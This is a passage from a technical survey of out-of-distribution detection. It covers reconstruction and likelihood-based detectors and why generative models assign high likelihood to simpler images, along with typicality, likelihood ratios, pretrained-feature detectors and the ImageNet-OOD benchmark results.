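The R² term penalises a large ball, and the sum penalises examples outside it. The engineer sets ν, a number between 0 and 1, to control how many examples can fall outside the ball. The anomaly score of a new input is its distance from c.

Deep SVDD trains a neural network to produce features close to a point c, which is fixed in advance, by minimising the average squared distance of the training features from c. A network could do this perfectly by mapping every input to c, including anomalies, so the method restricts the network, for instance by removing the constant terms from its layers. The restricted network can still lose information needed to detect anomalies, because training favours discarding whatever varies among normal examples and does nothing to preserve features on which only anomalies would differ.

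### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an input x into a short code, and the decoder produces a reconstruction x̂ from the code. Engineers train both on normal data to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The anomaly score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², on the assumption that the trained networks will reconstruct other data less accurately.

Suppose the normal data are pairs of equal numbers between −1 and 1, such as (0.5, 0.5). The encoder can reduce each pair to its average, m, and the decoder can output (m, m), so every normal pair comes back unchanged. The pair (0.5, −0.5) comes back as (0, 0), with a squared error of 0.5, so the detector can flag it. But the pair (10, 10) also comes back unchanged, although its numbers are at least ten times as large as any in training. The error measures how far an input departs from the pattern the autoencoder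 learned, not how far it is from the training data.

Detection also depends on the length of the code. With two numbers in the code, the autoencoder could copy every pair perfectly and would flag nothing, while too short a code loses the details of normal inputs. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) describes this sensitivity as a persistent weakness of reconstruction methods.

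A newer variant uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images in many small steps. The detector hides part of an image, has the model fill in the gap, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Barkley and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one such method, with CIFAR-10 as its normal data, had an AUROC of 0.992 on photographs of house numbers but only 0.557 on photographs of celebrities' faces. The method also needed about 10,000 passes through the network per image.

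### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model can estimate the density p(x) of the training data directly. A detector then rejects inputs with a low density, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. Engineers train the model to maximize the average log density, usually called the log-likelihood, of its training images.

Several kinds of network can do this. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses a random code and gives a lower bound on the likelihood. A flow, such as the model Glow, uses an invertible function f to turn an image into a vector z that should look like simple Gaussian noise. Its log-likelihood has two parts:

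log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first part is the log density of z under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether deep generative models give unfamiliar images a low likelihood. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

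| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, held out | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, since each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The geometric mean density of the house-number images was therefore about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of the CIFAR-10 pictures. A detector that flags low-density images would almost always rate the house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 pictures.

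PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same result. Glow trained on faces assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces, and Glow trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to both house numbers and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have removed it. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

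### Why simpler images get higher likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the higher likelihoods for house numbers. The Gaussian part of the likelihood was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term more than offset this. They then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

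Their explanation is that house numbers vary less. Take a single pixel and a Gaussian model with mean m and variance s². For other data with the same mean and variance v, the average log density is

−½ log(2πs²) − v/(2s²)

This rises as v falls, so any less varied data with the same mean get a higher average likelihood than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues extended the reasoning to their constant-volume Glow. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN has a lower variance in each colour channel. The expected log-likelihood of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10 comes out as approximately

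(1/(2σ²)) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The numbers are the differences in variance for the three colours, σ² is the variance of the model's Gaussian noise, and each α depends on the network's weights. Since squares can't be negative, no setting of the weights gives CIFAR-10 a higher average likelihood than SVHN. The paper describes this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

This explains the one-way effect. It also implies that moving an image's pixel values closer to mid-grey raises its likelihood, which they confirmed. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. However, the derivation is only an approximation around the average image and applies to one kind of flow. It doesn't explain why PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same pattern, although low variance may well be part of the reason for them too.

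### Typical sets

Another explanation starts from the fact that the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. In a Gaussian with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so samples lie at a distance of about √1000 ≈ 31.6. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7.

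For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the density at the origin is about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance r is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, so the probability that a sample falls in the shell is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2), which peaks at about r = 31.6. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set.

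Nalisnick and three of the same colleagues, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), suspected that image models behave similarly. On this view, house numbers have a high density in the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, just as the origin does in the Gaussian. Their remedy is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a single input, the score is

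|−log p(x) − H|

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, its entropy. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, this equals |r² − 1000| / 2. It is below 45 for about 95% of samples and 500 for the origin.

However, a likelihood is a single number, and very different inputs can share it. The point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other coordinates are 0 scores almost exactly 0, although that first coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean. The 2019 paper also reports a practical failure, in which detection on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

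### Likelihood ratios and input complexity

Li and colleagues object to likelihood as a score on more general grounds. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is OOD:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

A generative model of normal data estimates only p(x | ID), the density of an input x under the normal data. An input with a low density under the normal data might have an even lower density under the out-of-distribution data, so a low p(x | ID) alone does not show that the input is out-of-distribution.

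They illustrate this with ID data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data has its peak at 0, so it assigns 2 and −2 the same likelihood, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Its likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Shifting the model's peak far to the left makes it fit the ID data very badly, but its likelihood then ranks points by how far right they lie, which raises the AUROC to about 0.92. Among flows of different sizes trained on faces, Li and colleagues also found no consistent link between how well a model fitted the faces and how well it detected CIFAR-10.

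A natural fix is to supply the missing part of the ratio. In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed doing this with a second, background model trained on corrupted copies of the training images. These copies keep general pixel statistics but lose much of what is specific to the training set. The score is log p(x) − log p_background(x), and low values count as anomalous. If an image is likely only because it is smooth, both models should assign it a high likelihood, and the subtraction should cancel the effect of smoothness.

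Also in 2019, Serrà and colleagues proposed replacing the background model with an ordinary image compressor. Their anomaly score is the number of bits implied by the generative model's likelihood minus the number the compressor needs, which measures the image's complexity. If the compressor needs 5.5 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3.5 for a house number, the averages in the table above give scores of 3.464 − 5.5 ≈ −2.0 and 2.389 − 3.5 ≈ −1.1. The house number now correctly has the higher anomaly score.

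These repairs have had mixed results. The next table gives AUROC values that Barkley and colleagues took from an earlier comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. Density of states estimation, the last method, computes several statistics from a generative model and flags inputs whose values are rare among the training data.

| Method | House numbers | Faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound from a diffusion model | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
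| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| Density of states estimation | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.571 |

An AUROC of 0.064 means that the ratio nearly always ranked house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images. This result reflects the particular background model more than ratios in general, since the background model is the ratio's denominator. The CIFAR-100 results in the last column are more informative. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size and style as CIFAR-10 but of other classes, and all four methods are close to chance on it, so they respond mainly to visual novelty. Nalisnick and colleagues had similarly concluded that their models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than meaning.

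### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect generative model would not be enough to determine which inputs are anomalous.

Their argument relies on the fact that a density is an amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume. Stretching the axis in one place spreads the same probability over more length and lowers the density there. Take a continuous variable X with a positive density p and cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. Let U = F(X). For any u between 0 and 1,

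P(U ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

so U is uniform between 0 and 1 and has a density of 1 everywhere. The same result follows from the change-of-variables rule, which divides the old density by the slope of the mapping. The slope of F at x is p(x), and p(x)/p(x) = 1.

For a standard Gaussian, the density is about 0.4 at 0 and about 0.00013 at 4, so a density threshold would flag the 4. The mapping turns 0 into 0.5 and 4 into about 0.99997. The new values contain the same information as the old ones, but both have a density of 1, so no density threshold can separate them. The typicality test also fails because every point has the same log density. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar mapping, applied one coordinate at a time, flattens distributions in any number of dimensions.

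They also prove the stronger result that a suitable choice of coordinates can give the points almost any densities, including ones that rank the oddest points as the most normal. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a model to turn images into standard Gaussian noise therefore doesn't guarantee that outliers end up in the sparse regions.

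Le Lan and Dinh draw from this the principle that, with unlimited data, a method should give the same result for any two equivalent descriptions of an object. Density methods violate this principle, but a perfect classifier satisfies it because it would recognize a cat from either raw pixels or an encrypted version of them.

Density can mislead even when nobody has deliberately scrambled the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even pixel values, which seem a natural choice, depend on film, sensors and image processing that engineers designed for other purposes. They also construct an example in ordinary colour coordinates. Most pixels in an image are one of many nearly black shades, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but these all fall in a tiny range of colours, so their density equals that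 of the nearly black ones. A perfect density model therefore flags only the grey.

Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. An ordinary density threshold is the special case in which the background density is uniform in whatever coordinates the engineer used. Choosing the background density makes the assumption about anomalies explicit, but someone still has to guess what the anomalies will be like.

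Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue instead that the true density of CIFAR-10 is low at house numbers and that trained models misestimate it. Le Lan and Dinh point out that this conclusion assumes that the two image distributions don't overlap. If house numbers are impossible under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, their true density is zero and stays zero under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so a perfect model would flag them. If they are only very improbable, the argument from coordinates applies. Le Lan and Dinh think overlap is hard to rule out, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images gives every possible image a positive density.

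*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) complicates both the typicality and the misestimation accounts. It notes that certain energy-based models, another kind of generative model, do give these outliers lower likelihoods. But its experiments indicate that these models' densities can be inaccurate at such points, so detecting outliers correctly does not prove that a model's density is correct.

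The two sides of this dispute partly agree. Zhang and colleagues also show that no test can beat random guessing when nothing is specified about the distribution of outliers, which is consistent with the learnability results for classifiers.

### Pretrained representations

If a detector's assumptions lie in its choice of coordinates, one can look for coordinates in which inputs with similar meanings are close together. Large pretrained networks are an obvious source. Barkley and colleagues fitted two detectors to the features of such networks, using only unlabelled normal data and leaving the networks' weights unchanged.

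One detector is the Mahalanobis distance with a single average and a single covariance matrix for all the data, since there are no labels to separate the classes. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features. From it, the detector estimates s(z), the direction and steepness with which the log density rises at the feature vector z, and κ(z), a measure of how the density curves there. It then computes

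T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = 1,000, so T = r²/1000. T is close to 1 for ordinary samples and 0 at the origin, so it measures typicality. T need not be close to 1 for real features, so the detector learns which values are common in the normal data and flags rare ones.

The table gives AUROC values for three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision networks trained without labels. The normal data are CIFAR-10 in the CIFAR-100 column and 200 ImageNet classes in the SSB-hard and NINCO columns. These last two datasets contain classes outside ImageNet.

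| Network | Detector | CIFAR-100 | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Small | ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.617 | 0.612 |
| Base | Mahalanobis | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Base | ReSCOPED | 0.919 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Large | Mahalanobis | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |
| Large | ReSCOPED | 0.969 | 0.855 | 0.910 |

On CIFAR-100, where the likelihood methods were close to chance, both detectors reached about 0.97 with the largest network. The choice of detector also mattered less as the network grew. Barkley and colleagues conclude that a good representation matters more than a sophisticated score, and the table supports this conclusion, at least for these two detectors.

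The improvement isn't universal. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on house numbers fell slightly as the network grew, from 0.997 to 0.983. Among language models, the Mahalanobis AUROC on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, rose from 0.791 with the older model BERT to 0.903 with Qwen3-4B. But BERT did better on a benchmark that sets film reviews against other texts, scoring 0.965 to Qwen3-4B's 0.951. The researchers chose a noise setting in ReSCOPED by testing how well it separated house numbers from faces, so the method's development used some OOD examples.

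These detectors add little computation to a model already in use. ReSCOPED took about 5.4 milliseconds per request with Qwen3-4B on a single graphics card and could reject the request before the model began answering.

### Comparing an image with class names

A zero-shot detector needs only a list of the class names that count as normal. It relies on a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give pictures and matching text similar representations. The detector measures the similarity between an image and a phrase for each name, such as "a photo of a truck", and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. Maximum concept matching (MCM), a simple version, flags an image when no name has a large share.

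With only normal names to choose from, a fox might match "cat" quite well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, add names of things that might turn up instead. For OOD classes that resemble the normal ones, they give a multimodal language model one representative picture of each normal class and ask it for lookalikes. For more distant classes, a language model suggests a label, an image generator draws it, and the multimodal model uses the drawing to suggest further labels. The score is

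S(x) = largest share of a normal name − 0.25 × largest share of an added name

Suppose the normal names are "cat" and "truck" and the added names are "fox" and "van". A cat with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order, scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. A fox with shares of 0.2, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.05 scores 0.2 − 0.175 = 0.025. A threshold between the two scores would flag the fox.

In tests with two small sets of similar ImageNet classes, this method let through an average of 4.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, compared with 7.4% for MCM. Given the true names of the OOD classes, it let through 0.2%, so most of its error comes from guessing the wrong names. When all 1,000 ImageNet classes counted as normal, even the best version let through 57% of OOD images.

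The careful guessing also helped only slightly. On a set of bird species, replacing the generated names with random dictionary words raised the share of OOD images let through from 3.9% to 4.3%. The main benefit may come from giving unfamiliar images some other name to match.

### Pooling the words of a text

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, with its own feature vector. Detectors for text usually average these vectors and apply a distance score to the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging can remove the difference between normal and anomalous texts. In its example, each normal text has one token with features near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each anomalous text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0).

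The method uses attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the content of the tokens. For a learned vector w, each token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β wᵀz), where β controls how strongly the weights favour the tokens that best match w. If w = (1, 1) and β = 1, then wᵀz in the normal text is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of wᵀz is about 1.93. In the anomalous text, wᵀz is 0 for both tokens, so the average is 0. The detector compares this average with the same average over the whole training corpus and adds up the squared differences over many learned vectors. With β set to 0 and suitable vectors, the result is the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average.

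The test used a model that summarizes BBC news articles. The table shows the share of OOD texts that each detector, using features of the input text, let through when it accepted 95% of normal texts. The average covers Reddit posts, casual dialogues and two news collections.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 39.7% |
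| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 4.7% |

News from another publisher is arguably a covariate shift, since it can still be summarised well. But it may be useful for a detector to flag it. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

Likelihood also worked poorly in this setting. Perplexity, which is low when the model assigns its own output a high probability, gave an AUROC of 0.417 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, worse than chance. It worked better in translation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the source sentence leaving fewer acceptable outputs, so that uncertainty about the output is more likely to reflect an unfamiliar input. But no method did well in translation. With features from the translation model's output, AP-OOD still let through 70.4% of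 OOD texts.

### In-distribution with respect to which training data?

A general-purpose language model lacks the reasonably clear reference that the summariser has in the BBC articles. Its developers pretrain it on a vast collection of text, fine-tune it on instructions with example responses, and then adjust it further, often using people's preferences between answers. Outsiders often can't inspect the pretraining data. Hofmann and colleagues list the proprietary data and the several phases of training as obstacles to applying their method to large language models.

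*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) proposes defining OOD separately for each stage. An input is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance because its density is below a threshold τ_k. It is OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters for the task. The paper calls a stage's data fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summaries or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample.

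One example is a programming request in an unusual format. The pretraining data may contain plenty of similar code, while the fine-tuning data contain no instructions in that format. If the model fails, it probably misread the instruction rather than lacked the knowledge, and these two problems have different remedies.

The definition also clarifies what detectors for pretrained networks achieve. When Barkley and colleagues fit a detector to CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-100 photograph of a porcupine is OOD relative to the detector's reference data. But it may well be ID relative to the pretraining data, because collections of that size are likely to include porcupines. That would help explain why the features separate the two datasets so well. It also means the results provide little evidence about how well the detector would catch things that were missing from pretraining too. In the zero-shot method,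 the reference is a list of names, and "ID" means only that an image matches one of them.

If a stage can't be observed, naming it doesn't let anyone estimate its density or check the threshold. Where a density is available, it still depends on the coordinates, and someone has to decide which stages matter for the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system needs only usable signs that it is handling an input poorly. That is practical, but it changes the question from where an input came from to whether the model will get it wrong. They also count exact multiplication of very long numbers as OOD, even though a model might fail at it however many examples it was trained on.

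## Telling a new appearance from a new meaning

Most of the detection results so far come from tests that treat one dataset as normal and take the OOD images from another. The two datasets usually differ in more than their classes. House numbers, for example, are not among the classes of CIFAR-10, but photographs of them also differ from CIFAR-10 images in their colours, their backgrounds and how they were cropped and shrunk. A detector that responds only to such differences would pass the test without detecting that the objects are new.

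### A detector that uses only colours

Ahmed and Courville tested how well colour alone can identify out-of-distribution images. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and flagged images with a low likelihood. This model describes how common each shade is, but not how pixels form shapes. The table gives its average precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. TinyImageNet contains small pictures of objects, and LSUN and iSUN contain scenes.

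| Images to flag | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 99.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 99.8% |
| iSUN | 99.2% |
| One CIFAR-10 class left out of training | 11.2% |

In the last row, about one test image in ten belonged to the missing class, so random scores would give about 10%. The colour model was almost perfect on four of the usual tests but close to useless when the new class came from the same dataset. TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so part of the model's near-perfect score there came from flagging familiar animals as new.

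The cropped LSUN images are an exception because most of them are patches of nearly uniform colour, so their pixel values lie well within the range of CIFAR-10. The same overlap affected house numbers under generative models. A measure of how many edges an image contains still gave an average precision of about 87.5% on the cropped LSUN images.

### Holding out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville conclude from cases like the bed in the kitchen that OOD detection has no clear meaning until someone states the task. They also give the example of a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, shown to a classifier trained only to tell lions from tigers. They think the classifier should divide the probability equally between the two labels.

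One proposed set of tests for object recognition keeps the source of the images fixed. An engineer removes one class from a dataset, trains a classifier on the rest, and measures how well a detector flags the missing class. This is repeated for every class, because a single choice of missing classes might happen to suit one method. The tests use CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a similar ten-class dataset with fewer labelled images), and five groups of closely related ImageNet classes. The ImageNet groups resemble practical uses such as alerting a biologist to a species that the classifier has never learned.

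The table gives the average precision of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The last column gives results for a network that was also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated.

| Dataset | Random scores | MSP | MSP with rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 21.1% | 24.4% |
| 12 hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| 10 cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
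| 9 snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| 6 spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| 6 fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% |

The CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled 96% of familiar images correctly, but their confidence was a poor indicator of whether an image came from the class left out of training. Detection scores ranged from 14.1% for automobiles to 49.1% for deer. Automobiles may be hard to detect because trucks remain among the labels.

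If only one animal in the training set has fur, a classifier can recognise it by texture and ignore its shape, and will then accept any other furry animal. The rotation task addresses this possible cause of failure, because working out which way up an animal is requires some knowledge of its shape. Adding the task raised average precision from 38.1% to 53.1% when cats were left out of training, but on the five ImageNet groups it added less than 2 points, often within the variation between training runs.

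Better classification alone didn't bring the same benefit. Covering a random patch near the centre of each training image raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.0% to 96.3%, but average precision in detection fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. The fall is too small to show that masking does harm, but the added accuracy clearly didn't help detection.

Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, build the same idea into the definition of OOD. They define an input as OOD by its semantic content, such as the class it shows, rather than by its resemblance to the training images. They argue that detectors fitted to the training distribution inherit its biases and so flag familiar classes in unfamiliar forms. On handwritten digits and everyday photographs, a detector that used extracted semantic information raised fewer false alarms and caught more OOD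 inputs that shared incidental features with the training data. The definition is attractive, but applying it requires a reliable way to extract semantic information, which is also difficult.

### A cat and a dog-or-vehicle classifier

Some cases remain ambiguous even when the task is stated. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier with two labels, dog and vehicle, that receives a picture of a cat. According to the labels, the cat is a new class. But a network can separate dogs from vehicles using features that most animals share, so it may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. If the first label had been "animal", the cat would belong to a familiar class, and the training set would have been a biased sample of animals.

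By definition, covariate shift leaves p(y | x) unchanged, so whether an input counts as covariate shift depends on the choice of labels y. Renaming an output from "dog" to "animal" turns the cat from class novelty into covariate shift without changing the picture or the network's weights. A detector that uses only the image and the network's features gives the cat the same score under both names, so if it raises an alarm, the alarm is correct under only one of them.

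Even with the names fixed, a difference in meaning may not be visible. A viola is larger than a violin, but people usually need to see the two side by side to compare their sizes, so a photograph of one alone may not show which it is. A difference in appearance can also be a difference in meaning. In a program that sorts photographs from drawings, the categories are defined entirely by style, which other tasks ignore.

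Whether an image has a new appearance or a new meaning therefore depends on the set of labels, and some images are borderline whatever the labels are. A benchmark can still test the difference if its makers leave out the borderline images.

### How ImageNet-OOD chose its new classes

Yang and colleagues built such a benchmark for ImageNet. The 1,000 classes of the standard collection come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, whose makers gathered all the images in the same way. Images of new classes taken from ImageNet-21K therefore differ little in source from the standard ones. ImageNet-21K's categories are entries in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree with general terms above specific ones.

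Many of the extra categories overlap with the 1,000 familiar classes. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes pictures of ice cream, which is already an ImageNet class. The researchers removed every category above or below a familiar class in the WordNet hierarchy. WordNet misses some overlaps, since it does not place cattle under "herbivore", so they also removed everything under "organism". As a result, the benchmark can't show how well a detector finds new animal or plant species.

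They dealt with cases like the cat by asking how general each familiar label could become before it merged with another. In a simple tree, "thing" divides into "animal" and "vehicle". If the only classes are dogs and vehicles, "dog" can widen to "animal", so a cat falls under a familiar label and the benchmark leaves it out. If horses are also a class, "dog" can't widen to "animal" without including them, so the cat counts as a new class.

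The remaining problem was that some candidate categories look like ImageNet classes. Nearly every picture of an aqualung, a breathing apparatus, shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet class. Comparing the 5,074 candidates left with all 1,000 classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so the researchers compared each candidate only with classes that share its parent in WordNet, such as a coffee maker with a microwave. This left 13,831 pairs. The method assumes that classes in distant branches rarely look alike. That assumption sometimes fails, as with the aqualung and the scuba diver, which are far apart in WordNet.

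After about 20 hours of selection and a six-hour review for mislabelled images, the dataset had 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

### Nine detectors on 13 networks

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The first two columns of results give the average AUROC for separating ordinary ImageNet images from new classes. OpenImage-O, the older benchmark, takes its new classes from a different photograph collection. In the last column, sketches of ImageNet classes replace the ordinary images, and the detector should still flag only the photographs of new classes.

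| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| Maximum cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

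ASH-B, which discards most feature values and makes the rest equal, beat the MSP by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. The largest gain over the MSP by any detector on ImageNet-OOD was 0.9 points. It came from the maximum cosine, which measures the angle between an image's features and the weights of each class.

The earlier gains may have come from images that look like textures or text. Among the images on which the detectors disagreed most, ViM tended to flag texture-like images more than the MSP did, and ASH-B tended to flag text-like ones. Both kinds seemed more common in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD. This part of the explanation is weaker than the averages in the table because it rests on inspecting a few dozen pictures.

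Every value in the last column is below 0.5, so all nine detectors usually ranked a sketch of a familiar class as stranger than a photograph of a new class. Classifiers mislabel many sketches, and rejecting those is useful, but the detectors also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues set each threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. The MSP then rejected 18% of the correctly labelled ordinary images, 41.9% of correctly labelled artworks, toys and other renditions of familiar classes, and 53.6% of correctly labelled images with blur, noise or similar damage. ViM rejected 22.2%, 68.8% and 85.3% of the same three groups.

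The researchers checked whether the renditions were easier to detect only because they are further from the training images than the new classes are. They measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet image with a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs. They then divided the renditions and the new classes into 100 groups each by distance and fitted a straight line to the AUROC of each set's groups. For the energy score, the line started between 0.850 and 0.874 for renditions and between 0.755 and 0.779 for new classes. ViM and ReAct also detected renditions more easily at equal distance, but for the MSP the two ranges overlapped. The comparison depends on how well the network measures distance, since one that is not very sensitive to artistic style would place a cartoon closer to the training images than it looks.

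### A zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

Yang and colleagues showed the effect more directly with a single ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and the MSP, the energy score, ViM and ReAct all rated it as more normal than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the label stayed the same and the confidence was still 98%, higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. However, the energy score now rated the picture as more normal than only 83.7% of those images, ViM 61.6%, and ReAct 61.4%.

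With a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, ViM and ReAct would accept the original picture and reject the zoomed one, although both show the same bird and have the same correct label. One picture isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but the results on thousands of renditions and damaged images are consistent with this example.

The researchers also tried seven detectors on five untrained copies of ResNet-50 with random weights. No image is more familiar than any other to an untrained network, so a detector should do no better than chance at separating ordinary ImageNet images from any other set. The detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag heavily blurred images as OOD, and they scored heavily noisy images and many renditions as more normal than ordinary photographs.

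Random filters still respond differently to smooth and grainy images, which is probably enough to move the scores. The test doesn't measure how much this contributes to a trained network's scores, but it shows that a detector can separate blurred from sharp images without having learned anything from the training data. Success on blurred images is therefore poor evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar ones. The chance result on ImageNet-OOD also suggests that the dataset matches ImageNet's low-level appearance.

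### The same scores with errors as the target

Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison for failure detection, where a detector should flag all images of new classes and any images of familiar classes that the classifier mislabels. On ordinary ImageNet images mixed with ImageNet-OOD, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.841 for the maximum logit. The MSP also did best in the other four mixtures they tried, with sketches, renditions, damaged images and OpenImage-O.

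The maximum logit was slightly better at finding new classes, and every new-class image is also an error. It still does worse here because of how the two scores treat familiar images that the classifier mislabels.

| Which images the score should rank as more normal | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled ImageNet images over new classes | 0.869 | 0.863 |
| Mislabelled ImageNet images over new classes | 0.547 | 0.618 |
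| Correctly labelled over mislabelled ImageNet images | 0.864 | 0.777 |

The AUROC for new classes is a weighted average of the first two rows:

AUROC = P(correct) × A_correct + P(wrong) × A_wrong

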